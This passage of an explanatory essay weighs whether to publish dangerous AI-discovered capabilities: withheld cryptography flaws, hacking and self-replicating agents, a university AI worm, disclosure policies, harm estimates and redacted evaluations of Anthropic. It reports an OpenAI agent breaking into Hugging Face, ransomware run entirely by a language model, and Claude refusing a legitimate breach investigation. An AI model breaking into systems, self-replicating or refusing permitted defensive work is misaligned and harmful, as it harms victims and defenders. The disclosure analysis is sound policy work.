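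Anthropic published the AES attack in full, even though AES is used almost everywhere. The attack works only on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, and even then it needs an impossible amount of data. Wide use of an algorithm therefore does not by itself make a finding too dangerous to publish. The danger depends on whether somebody could use the finding to attack systems that rely on the algorithm. Anthropic ended its July article by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that could be used this way, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

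### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but judged that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat." *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported the same day that the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies endorsed the faster move, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto).

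The agencies did not say who had made the discoveries. The *Financial Times* reported on December 3 that Anthropic and OpenAI had made them, and the companies confirmed it two days later, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say that each found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

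This time an attacker might have real systems to use the method on, and the people who run those systems can't replace their cryptography quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace theirs. Most defenders also have little use for the method, because the remedy is to switch to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. A bank can do that without knowing how the attack works. HAWK's designers and reviewers, however, mostly needed the technical details.

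Outsiders could confirm very little about the discovery. The strongest support came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms currently in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. But the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Two governments would be unlikely to back a discovery that did not exist, but the public cannot check how serious it is.

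A fuller check might be possible without publishing the method. An independent cryptographer could create a new key and challenge the companies to recover it. Success would prove that the attack works and reveal little about how. This test would require an attack that is practical to run, and the companies have not said they have one. The cryptographer would also have to learn which algorithm was involved.

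### What the silence cost

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian wrote that NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, said very little in the first days, and that the academics who knew the details had, as he understood it, promised to keep them secret. Other people, some of whom had been briefed, posted hints online, and specialists studied the NSA's guidance for clues about which algorithms were weak. Attackers can learn where to look from any warning specific enough to help defenders set priorities.

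Anthropic unintentionally added to the confusion by publishing unrelated research on November 30 about the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to anything in use. When the NSA issued its warning two days later without details, it was unclear whether the two were connected. The companies could deny a connection in one sentence without revealing any of the withheld details, and they did so on December 5.

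Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should move quickly to the new algorithms. Soghoian worried most that frightened organizations would move too quickly. Replacing cryptography in a hurry can take important systems offline, and an organization that doesn't know which of its algorithms are weak may replace the wrong ones first.

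The warning prompted action even though the method was withheld. The two companies moved up their own migration, which had been several years away, and the US standards agency said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse said nobody should treat it as optional.

### What made withholding workable

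Withholding details worked best where a fix was already known. The Paraphrase team had a fix almost immediately and needed the quiet period to improve it and get it to suppliers. The cryptography companies had replacement standards ready, although installing them everywhere will take years. In the botulinum case, the remedy already existed, but the people who could have shown this couldn't get the microbe.

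Withholding details also works better when few people need them. A DNA company needs repaired software more than thousands of redesigned toxins, and a bank needs the new standard more than the withheld details. The botulinum case met this condition too, since only specialist laboratories test antitoxins. Withholding went wrong there because the laboratory that found the toxin also controlled who could work on it and did not have to explain refusals. The IBBIS arrangement is better mainly because a separate organization handles requests under published rules. In the cryptography case, governments can share details with one another, but the companies have announced no way for independent researchers to apply.

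None of the three cases had a good end date. The botulinum condition was sensible, but the discoverers could delay the tests it depended on. IBBIS plans to review requests forever, and the joint statement on cryptography does not say whether the companies will ever publish. An end date matters least where outsiders can get access in the meantime, but it matters a great deal for the cryptography findings because only a small group can check them. The companies could promise to publish once most important systems have moved to the new standards.

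### What an open-weight model lacks

An agent built on an open-weight model lacks the first of these advantages, a known fix. The AI tools in the Paraphrase Project were also open, so open weights alone don't explain the difference. Withholding details worked in that project because a protein design is harmless until someone makes the protein, so a few dozen DNA suppliers could block the danger even though anyone could create the designs on a laptop. An AI agent can cause harm without such a step, and thousands of separate organizations have to secure the computers it could attack.

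Withholding the details makes sense as an exception when a demonstration relies on one flaw in one product and the maker has not yet released a fix. The Epoch AI team, for example, reported a Firefox flaw privately to Mozilla.

Open weights make a bigger difference to how long a secret lasts. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models. They have tightened security around those models and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial ones from helping people develop similar attacks. They control both the finding and, for now, two of the systems that could be used to make it again. If a team withholds a harness for an open-weight model, anyone can still use the model to look for another way of doing the same thing.

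The other conditions are easier to meet. Most defenders don't need a working agent because they can act on a description of what it did. Someone could manage access to the withheld details, as the University of Toronto plans to do for its worm, though Yassif's warning about cost applies here too. An end date is harder to choose because no antitoxin or new standard will end the danger, so a team would have to rely on regular checks of newer models.

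Even the cryptography companies may not have long, and they acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs." If downloadable models trailed closed ones in cryptography by the six to seven months that Barry estimated for hacking, and the companies released models this capable in December 2026, a downloadable model could find the weaknesses by about July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI should have only just replaced their own cryptography by then, but the deadline for Britain's highest-priority systems would still be more than three years away.

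## Weighing the warning against the help to misusers

Withholding details gave DNA suppliers time to repair their screening, but it kept scientists who doubted the botulinum result from testing it. To predict how a new case will turn out, a team has to work out what publication would change for attackers and for defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the main factors. It responds to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-writing model, because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy was a poor defense. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments hold outside computer security.

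### Who gains from a publication

A publication helps attackers only if they don't already have the knowledge, wouldn't soon get it otherwise, and can use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." The range depends on what the team releases. A new scientific insight can help even very capable attackers, who can build the rest themselves. Working code mostly helps less capable ones, because an expert could write it after reading the paper.

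Defenders gain from publication if it tells them something new, if a fix exists, and if the fix reaches the people who need it. Getting the fix to those people often takes longest. Guan and colleagues point out that a fix for the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya worms had been available for months before either struck.

These factors explain why fields differ in how readily they publish dangerous findings. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to its users automatically, so publishing usually helps defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. At the far extreme, publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

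Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that much AI misuse exploits social habits, which people can't update the way they update software. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognizing each other by voice.

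This reason applies less to agents that break into computers, because digital systems are generally the easiest to repair. But thousands of organizations would have to repair theirs, so publishing an agent is riskier than publishing a single software flaw, though probably less risky than publishing the master-key method.

### What a deadline does for a software flaw

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, follows a *90+30 policy* for coordinated disclosure. It gives the software's maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. If the maker misses the deadline, the team normally publishes anyway, though it may allow another 14 days when a fix is nearly ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days to fix it.

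When Google (2015) extended the 90-day deadline to the rest of the company, it argued that attackers invest considerably more than defenders in finding flaws. By the time Google finds a flaw in an important product, skilled attackers often know about it. They then learn little from its publication, while the one company that can repair the product has a reason to do so sooner because of the deadline.

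In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws earlier (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the maker and the product and says when the deadline expires, but it still withholds the technical details until the usual time. A team with a dangerous agent could likewise announce its finding first and decide later whether to publish the method.

A fixed deadline suits an agent like the Toronto worm less well. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) call the usual kind of disclosure practically infeasible for such agents and compare building one to teaching students how to break into systems. A team can't report the students' new skills to a company and wait for a fix.

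After 90 days, many organizations would still have the same neglected machines, and attackers might have a better model to put in the harness. Happe and colleagues cite a research prototype whose results improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with models released around November 2025. The team should still follow the usual process for reporting any specific flaws its agent finds. For the harness, regular checks of newer models could replace a deadline.

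### One detail at a time

Different parts of a paper about an agent are useful to different people. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite, publishes its measurements but withholds its templates for generating content. It argues that would-be manipulators can already buy the know-how, while defenders need the measurements to judge how serious the problem is. The first argument would also support releasing the templates, unless some people would use free templates but never pay for the know-how. Those people are a good reason to treat the templates differently from the measurements.

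Guan and colleagues made similar choices about their worm. For each detail, they considered how much removing it would make the threat harder for other researchers to understand. They withheld the agent's tools but plan to release the whole test environment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly describes some research on assessing dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing *more* dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

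A team can make such choices more explicit by comparing two estimates for each detail. The first is added protection, meaning the damage that publishing this detail would prevent beyond what the rest of the paper prevents. The second is the expected harm:

expected harm = N × p × D × T

Here N is the number of would-be misusers who have everything they need except this detail, p is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, D is the average damage each time, and T is the number of years before they would get it anyway. The team should publish the detail if the added protection is greater than the expected harm.

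People disagree about what should count toward T. Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, because every team could use the others as an excuse. They suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. They would also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to what is already in print. That goes too far for a detail anyone can already download, since withholding it protects nobody. T should therefore reflect what is already public, how fast attackers are learning and how fast models are improving, but not what other research teams might decide to publish.

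### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team finds that an agent built on a downloadable model can break into the booking systems of small hotels. An average attack would cost $200,000. The team has to decide about three details:

| Detail | People who lack only this (N) | Chance of use per year (p) | Years until they would have it (T) | Expected attacks | Expected harm | Added protection |
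|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finding and its limits | 20 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| The model's name | 40 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| The harness | 300 | 10% | 0.5 | 15 | $3 million | $500,000 |

The team should publish the finding, because hotels can respond by requiring a second step at login. It should also name the model, though the case for doing so is only slightly stronger than the case against. The name helps outsiders check the result, and an attacker could find it in about five weeks by trying different models. The team should withhold the harness. The $500,000 figure assumes that security companies can get the harness through vetted access, so full release would help only the few defenders who don't apply.

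The decision about the harness depends heavily on T. If general-purpose agents could do the same job within a month, the harness would lead to 2.5 extra attacks instead of 15. The expected harm would fall to $500,000, equal to the value of the added protection. If T were any shorter, the team should release the harness. The team can partly check the assumed value of T by giving the newest general-purpose agent the same task without the harness.

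The decision would also change if the vetting process never opened. Security companies could then get the harness only through full release, which might raise the protection added by publishing to $3.5 million. That is more than the expected harm of $3 million, so the team should publish. The case for withholding therefore depends partly on vetted access, and a team that relies on it has to make sure it works.

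Nobody can count the people who lack only one detail, so N is probably the weakest estimate. With 50 such people instead of 300, the harness would again break even. The formula is still useful because it shows how large an error would change each decision. The expected harm from publishing the finding could be almost 20 times higher without changing the decision, but doubling the expected harm from publishing the model's name would reverse that one.

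The three decisions also affect one another. Publishing the finding may lead more people to look for a harness, so the team should weigh the benefits and risks again after each choice. It should also estimate how much damage misusers could do with next year's models, which few teams seem to consider. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers that introduced hacking agents. Only two said explicitly that better models would increase the potential for abuse.

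### Ten teams and one mistake

Even if a team applies this test carefully and keeps its harness private, others may build a similar one and publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze situations in which any one member of a group can act for everyone. Their example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea for it to happen.

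Suppose ten teams have each built the same dangerous harness, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each team judges honestly and independently but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. In general, with k teams and an error rate of q, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if no team is selfish, because the most optimistic team can publish without the others' agreement.

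The calculation assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently, but they read the same papers and may share blind spots. If they always erred together, the chance would be only 10%, so the true figure is probably between 10% and the calculated one.

Teams could reduce the risk by sharing their reasoning, discounting their own optimism or deferring to the group. A majority vote among the ten teams would go wrong only if at least six were wrong, which would happen about once in 7,000 votes. But the teams would have to know about each other, and telling other teams about a dangerous finding is a kind of disclosure.

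A team that can't consult anyone can still reason that its choice matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others may have looked at the same evidence and decided against it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, works out what happens when everyone reasons this way. In one example, 15 teams each judge correctly 75% of the time, good and harmful papers are equally common, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one. If every team followed its own judgment, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. A rational team whose judgment favored publishing would publish only about 15% of the time.

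Private caution helps, but on the same assumptions a harmful paper would still come out about 43% of the time, and a useful one would go unpublished about 18% of the time. If the teams consulted each other and took a majority vote, they would be wrong in only about 2% of cases.

Teams show little sign of coordinating in this way. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito examined, 21 released their code and another six included the instructions given to the model. Four reported withholding or restricting the code for security reasons, and the other 23 did not mention whether it was available.

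People who defied their peers have often done a lot of good, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge as a serious objection that a rule of deferring to the group might have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to the papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. For AI agents, the objection applies much more to announcing a finding than to releasing code, because a lone team can warn the public that hotel booking systems are vulnerable without giving everyone a program that breaks into them.

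### The case for openness

The best argument for publishing everything is that outsiders can then find mistakes. These mistakes matter because a false alarm wastes defenders' time, and a false reassurance may be worse. In their December statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them," though they withheld the methods they used.

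*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that AI researchers could disclose their evidence without releasing everything they built, just as drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects without publishing how they make the drug. Researchers could announce a finding and their reasons for withholding the rest, then release it later. This works well for checking how many trials a team ran or how it counted refusals, but less well for checking the Toronto worm study's claim that the harness made the difference.

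A second argument is that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an essay written for the testing group ARC Evals, argues that how well developers protect their models depends partly on how dangerous they think the models are. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. The essay's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing such information are five to ten times as large as the downsides.

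That ratio doesn't apply to a working hacking agent, because it concerns the harm from faster AI progress rather than from crime. Publishing the results without the harness would also correct much of the complacency, but a company that doesn't want to believe a result can dismiss it more easily when nobody can repeat the experiment. The essay acknowledges that some information about an agent's design is hard to separate from its test results, and favors sharing small improvements of that kind.

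Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warn that secrecy could also give a few wealthy groups and countries too much control over AI. The people left out may include defenders in an emergency. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Opus to investigate. According to Happe and colleagues, the model's security safeguards made it refuse, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

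Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures could prevent much of this harm, partly by stopping laboratories from citing misuse as an excuse to withhold their advances. A vetting system can also approve security companies in advance, but it needs a quick way to admit newcomers because it can't easily approve every organization that might be attacked next.

### The case for restraint

A team that withholds code today can release it next month, but it can't take back code that people have downloaded. When a team is very uncertain, this favors waiting. But waiting can also do permanent harm if attackers break into hospitals that an earlier warning would have protected. This argument for waiting is most convincing when the delay is short and has a purpose, such as giving security companies time to test their software against the agent.

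The possibility of rare disasters is a stronger reason for restraint. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. In the invented hotel example, suppose one attack in 10,000 got out of control and did $10 billion of damage. The average cost of an attack would rise by $1 million, from $200,000 to $1.2 million. The expected harm from the harness would rise to $18 million, so the team should withhold it even if vetted access never opened. The expected harm from naming the model would rise to $240,000, four times the value of the added protection. Publishing the finding would still be worthwhile, because it would provide $2 million of protection and its expected harm would be $600,000.

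Nobody has data to support a figure like one in 10,000, and a researcher could justify withholding almost anything by imagining a bad enough outcome. Withholding a warning can also contribute to a disaster if a worm reaches organizations that never heard it. A team that relies on this argument should therefore explain how the particular detail could lead to the disaster. It can do so for code that spreads by itself after someone launches it, but would have more trouble with an agent that attacks one hotel at a time and stops when its operator does.

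### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases by what the teams published and what is known to have happened afterward. "None reported" means only that there is no public report.

| Case | Form of publication | Available fix | Already public | Known protective response | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avian flu papers, 2012 | Full, after advice to redact | Drugs and trial vaccines worked in tests | Methods, but not the key mutations | CDC list of mutations to watch for | None reported |
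| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Redacted, without the gene sequence | Existing antitoxins, untested at first | Seven other toxin types | Tests of existing antitoxins | None reported |
| Paraphrase Project, 2025 | Redacted, with vetted access | Updated screening software | The AI design tools | Suppliers updated their screening | None reported |
| HAWK attack, 2026 | Full, with code | None needed, as no system used HAWK | HAWK's design | None needed | None reported |
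| Cryptography in use, 2026 | Warning only | New standards, slow to install | Hints but no method | Faster migration | None reported |
| Firefox attacks, 2026 | Article, after a private report of one flaw | Mozilla's updates | The fixes the model studied | Mozilla fixed the reported flaw | None reported |
| Fudan self-replication, 2024–2025 | Paper and harness | No single fix | The models | None reported | None reported |
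| Palisade self-replication, 2026 | Full, with code and prompts | No single fix | The models and general harnesses | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic household devices, 2026 | Post describing the tests | Passwords and monitoring on each network | Palisade's code | None reported | None reported |
| NYU ransomware, 2025 | Redacted, but the program got out | Detection of known files | The idea, already in use by Russian hackers | Security companies added detection | None reported |
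| HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI, 2025 | Full, as ready-made tools | No single fix | The security programs they direct | Researchers tracked CyberStrikeAI servers | Yes, by suspected state hackers and others |
| Toronto worm, 2026 | Redacted, vetted access not yet open | Updates and divided networks | Palisade's code | None reported | None reported |

The clearest protective responses came where a few organizations could act for many others, as Mozilla and the DNA suppliers did. The studies of self-spreading agents have no comparable response on record, partly because a company that divides its network rarely announces which paper prompted the change. Palisade's full release and Toronto's redaction have shown no visible difference in their effects so far, but both are only months old, so this is weak evidence that the choice didn't matter.

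Confirmed misuse appears only with the ready-made tools, and newer evidence fits that pattern. Happe and colleagues report that someone used an open-source harness to autonomously hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance. They also describe JadePuffer, which in July 2026 became the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. Eleven months earlier, the NYU team had shown that this was possible, but Happe and colleagues do not connect the two. If the attackers reached the idea independently, withholding the NYU paper would not have helped defenders.

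The table can't include findings that a team never shared. Keeping those findings secret may have prevented some attacks, but it may also have left defenders unprepared for others.

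## Who decides, and by what rules

In nearly every AI case so far, the team that ran the experiment also decided how much of it to publish. Other people can influence a paper before it appears, but most of them see it late, and a team that disagrees with them can usually publish elsewhere.

| Who | When they usually see the work | What they can require | What the authors can do if they disagree |
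|---|---|---|---|
| University or employer | Before the experiment, if it needs a review | Changes to the experiment; an employer may also control publication | Appeal or leave |
| Funder | At the proposal stage | Safety conditions, or a promise to publish openly | Find other money |
| Conference or journal | When the authors submit a finished paper | An ethics analysis, access to code, changes to the text | Submit elsewhere |
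| Preprint server | Shortly before posting | A scholarly paper on a suitable subject | Use their own website |
| Developer of a closed model | When the team asks for access | Compliance with its terms, sometimes with a right to redact | Use an open-weight model |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Usually when everyone else does | Very little in practice | Carry on |
| Government | When it funds the work or the authors ask for advice | Grant conditions, and in some countries an export license | Depends on the law |

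University ethics boards are an unreliable check on this kind of research. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with outside groups, notes that these boards focus on protecting study participants. A study of an agent that attacks virtual machines has no human participants, so a board may have nothing to review. The University of Toronto had to develop new procedures for its worm.

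### What USENIX asks about ethics

USENIX Security, a leading conference on computer security, has unusually detailed rules. The *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) for its August 2026 meeting required every paper to include an ethics appendix. Authors had to identify everyone the research might affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done to reduce them, and justify both doing the research and publishing it. USENIX warned them not to pick a decision and then look for an argument to support it. It also said that approval from a university board was no substitute for this analysis, because such boards may not understand security research.

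USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the August 2027 meeting, strongly encourages the appendix but no longer requires it. Reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject it or ask for more information. USENIX expects most papers to need little ethical analysis and wants to save the effort for those with new or substantial risks. That is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but a team that doesn't realize its agent is dangerous can now submit a paper without discussing its ethics.

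The conferences IEEE Security and Privacy and ACM CCS have also emphasized ethical review in recent calls for papers, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*.

Conference reviewers see the work too late to change the experiment, and often too late to affect publication. A paper submitted to USENIX in February 2026 would not appear in the proceedings until August, but USENIX let authors give talks and post preprints in the meantime. Preprint servers don't referee papers, so a harness could be online for months before a committee decides that it shouldn't be released.

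USENIX has more influence over how researchers disclose individual software flaws. It expects them to tell the responsible company as soon as they find a flaw, and it may reject a paper if they haven't done so by submission and can't justify the delay. When a flaw affects many organizations, it suggests reporting it through a coordinating body such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

### When authors have to share their code

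Security conferences also want outsiders to be able to check results. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share their code and data publicly and permanently, and even a conditionally accepted paper can be rejected if they don't. In 2026 USENIX began asking for this material at submission, so that reviewers could use it.

A team's decision to withhold risky material can conflict with a requirement to publish it. In one example from the Partnership on AI, a team decides it can't responsibly publish its training data, and a conference that requires all data to be public rejects its paper. In another, a team discovers halfway through a project that part of the work is risky, but its funder has made open publication a condition of the grant.

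USENIX deals with this through exemptions. For 2026, authors could withhold material because of licensing restrictions, to protect the people they had studied, or "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed," but they had to explain the omission in the paper. USENIX gives unpatched exploits as an example of what authors might withhold, but expects them to share the rest. A team with an AI worm could therefore keep its harness private but would probably have to publish its test network, roughly as the Toronto team plans to do.

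The phrase "before defenses are deployed" fits the gap in DNA screening better than the worm, because no single defense will stop a worm. For 2027, USENIX refers only to "adversarial risk," which covers the worm more easily. Neither version requires authors to say when they will release what they have withheld.

In 2026 USENIX accepted papers only if authors kept public any material they had supplied at submission. Read literally, this meant a team could let reviewers run its harness only if it was willing to publish the harness too. The 2027 rules let authors submit material for review and state which parts they won't make public. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see the material, and they must keep it confidential. This could allow an outside check of a redacted paper, which readers of the Toronto study can't carry out themselves.

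However, USENIX's process for sharing material with reviewers is poorly suited to dangerous code. To keep reviewers anonymous, USENIX requires links that don't track who opens them, and it recommends hosting code on an outside website. After the NYU leak, a careful team should hesitate to upload a working worm there and send the link to unknown people. It would be safer for the conference to provide an isolated machine, or for reviewers to tell the authors which tests to run.

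The program committee decides whether a team's reason for withholding code is good enough. Its members are mostly researchers in the field, so they have the expertise to judge but may also have a stake in the answer. The 2026 committee included Xudong Pan of Fudan University, whose team had released its own self-replication harness, and employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. USENIX excludes reviewers who have recently worked with an author, but not those who merely study a similar topic. Osterholm raised a similar concern in 2012 about the experts who advised on the flu papers.

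Even so, requiring a reason improves on common practice. Of the 54 papers on hacking agents that Happe and Cito examined, 23 did not mention whether their code was available. USENIX would require those authors to either share the code or explain why they hadn't.

### ARC Evals overrules its own best guess

When the testing group ARC Evals, later renamed METR, published its experiments with language-model agents in 2023, it left out the complete records of the agents' runs and the more detailed accounts of what its harness did well and badly. It also published its reasoning for this decision, which few teams have done since.

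ARC Evals had some evidence that even a description can help people build more capable agents. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early agent program, said he was inspired by the description of the group's tests in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. ARC Evals thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because developers had independently built LangChain, another tool for making agents.

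ARC Evals' best guess was that publishing more would reduce risk overall and do little to advance dangerous abilities. It also guessed that most people with a stake in the decision would approve, so publishing more would not be unduly unilateral. But some of the people who reviewed a draft for risks had significant concerns, and ARC Evals chose to be cautious "for the time being." Safety researchers could ask for more of the material, and the group planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers.

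A few worried reviewers therefore outweighed the group's own estimate, much as the most cautious readers had the most influence over the Paraphrase paper. Deferring to the most cautious is easier to defend when the team can reverse the decision, and ARC Evals said it might release the material later if the risk became clearly minimal or further analysis made it more confident. It did not set a date to reconsider, and skeptics would have wanted the withheld records most. But it gave its reasons, so outsiders could at least argue with them.

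### Proposals for advice and early warning

To give researchers more help with publication decisions, the Partnership on AI wrote a white paper with six recommendations for researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. The paper also describes ways to release work gradually. A team can announce a release date in advance or set a date for reconsidering. It can also wait until protective measures are ready or until an outside event occurs, such as another group coming close to publishing the same thing.

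One of the partnership's ideas is a standing pool of experts, including security specialists and people from communities the research might affect, who would sign confidentiality agreements and advise teams on difficult cases. This would help a small team that has no security office and knows only its own field. An expert who knows about several unpublished projects could also notice when teams are about to make the same decision independently. The partnership acknowledges that review can become slow and burdensome, and that researchers may then avoid it.

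It is also hard to decide whom to warn about an agent that no single company can defend against. In June 2024 a group of researchers proposed coordinated disclosure for dangerous AI abilities in general. A US government office would collect reports from companies and independent researchers, then pass the important ones to agencies that could prepare defenses before the public learned of the abilities. Under the proposal, Congress would choose the office and strengthen the rules on who must report.

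This would suit a team that has a worm but no obvious company to report it to. The office would need a clear definition of a dangerous ability, though, and many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions were too vague. Companies worried about liability might report everything, which would make the useful warnings hard to find.

STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025, lists what AI developers should disclose about their tests for dangerous abilities, starting with chemistry and biology, so that readers can judge how rigorous the tests were. A team studying hacking agents could use the same approach to make sure a redacted paper still includes the number of trials and the test conditions. But STREAM doesn't cover whether the team should release an attack program.

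Few of these proposals have become routine. Congress does not appear to have created the reporting office, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the existing reporting requirements. There seems to be no standing pool of experts that any AI team can call on. USENIX doesn't require authors to follow STREAM. Some teams have improvised parts of these systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, took their cryptography findings to the government before announcing them.

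### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, chose its own redactions. Anthropic later gave METR access to internal data so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the risk.

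The redaction of the report is a clear example of an interested party deciding what outsiders may read, although the report didn't concern open-weight models or hacking. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers' work. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, gave the same reason to a House of Commons committee and added that the material was highly commercially sensitive. White (2026) acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

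The public may benefit from this secrecy if faster progress at other companies would be dangerous. Anthropic also benefits because its competitors learn less, and outsiders can't tell how much each benefit influenced its decision. The Partnership on AI had warned that a company might present protecting its intellectual property as responsible publication, though Anthropic was at least open about its commercial interest.

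In return, METR saw data that no outsider could otherwise have used. It was free to share its overall conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report.

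Readers of the report know roughly where the gaps are but can't see what was removed. This matters more than usual because, by METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same data.

METR had worked under tighter terms earlier in the fall. For a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. They added that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Readers learn little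 from knowing only that a company had the right to redact, so it helps when an evaluator reports how the company used it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

METR is also not fully independent. It is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission for access will find it hard to be operationally independent.

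The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, has suggested a compromise. On December 4, 2026, the day Anthropic declined to provide the full report, Byrne (2026) asked again for the company to provide it, this time in confidence, by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity might justify leaving material unpublished, but not withholding it from a committee whose job is to examine the risks. Confidential disclosure would largely address Anthropic's stated concern that competitors will learn something, though the company could reasonably worry about a leak. WHO made a similar arrangement for the flu papers at its Geneva meeting in 2012.

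Researchers who demonstrate an ability in an open-weight model don't have to accept such terms, because they already have the model. No company can veto their criticism or stop them from publishing something reckless.

### Why the NSABB has no counterpart in AI

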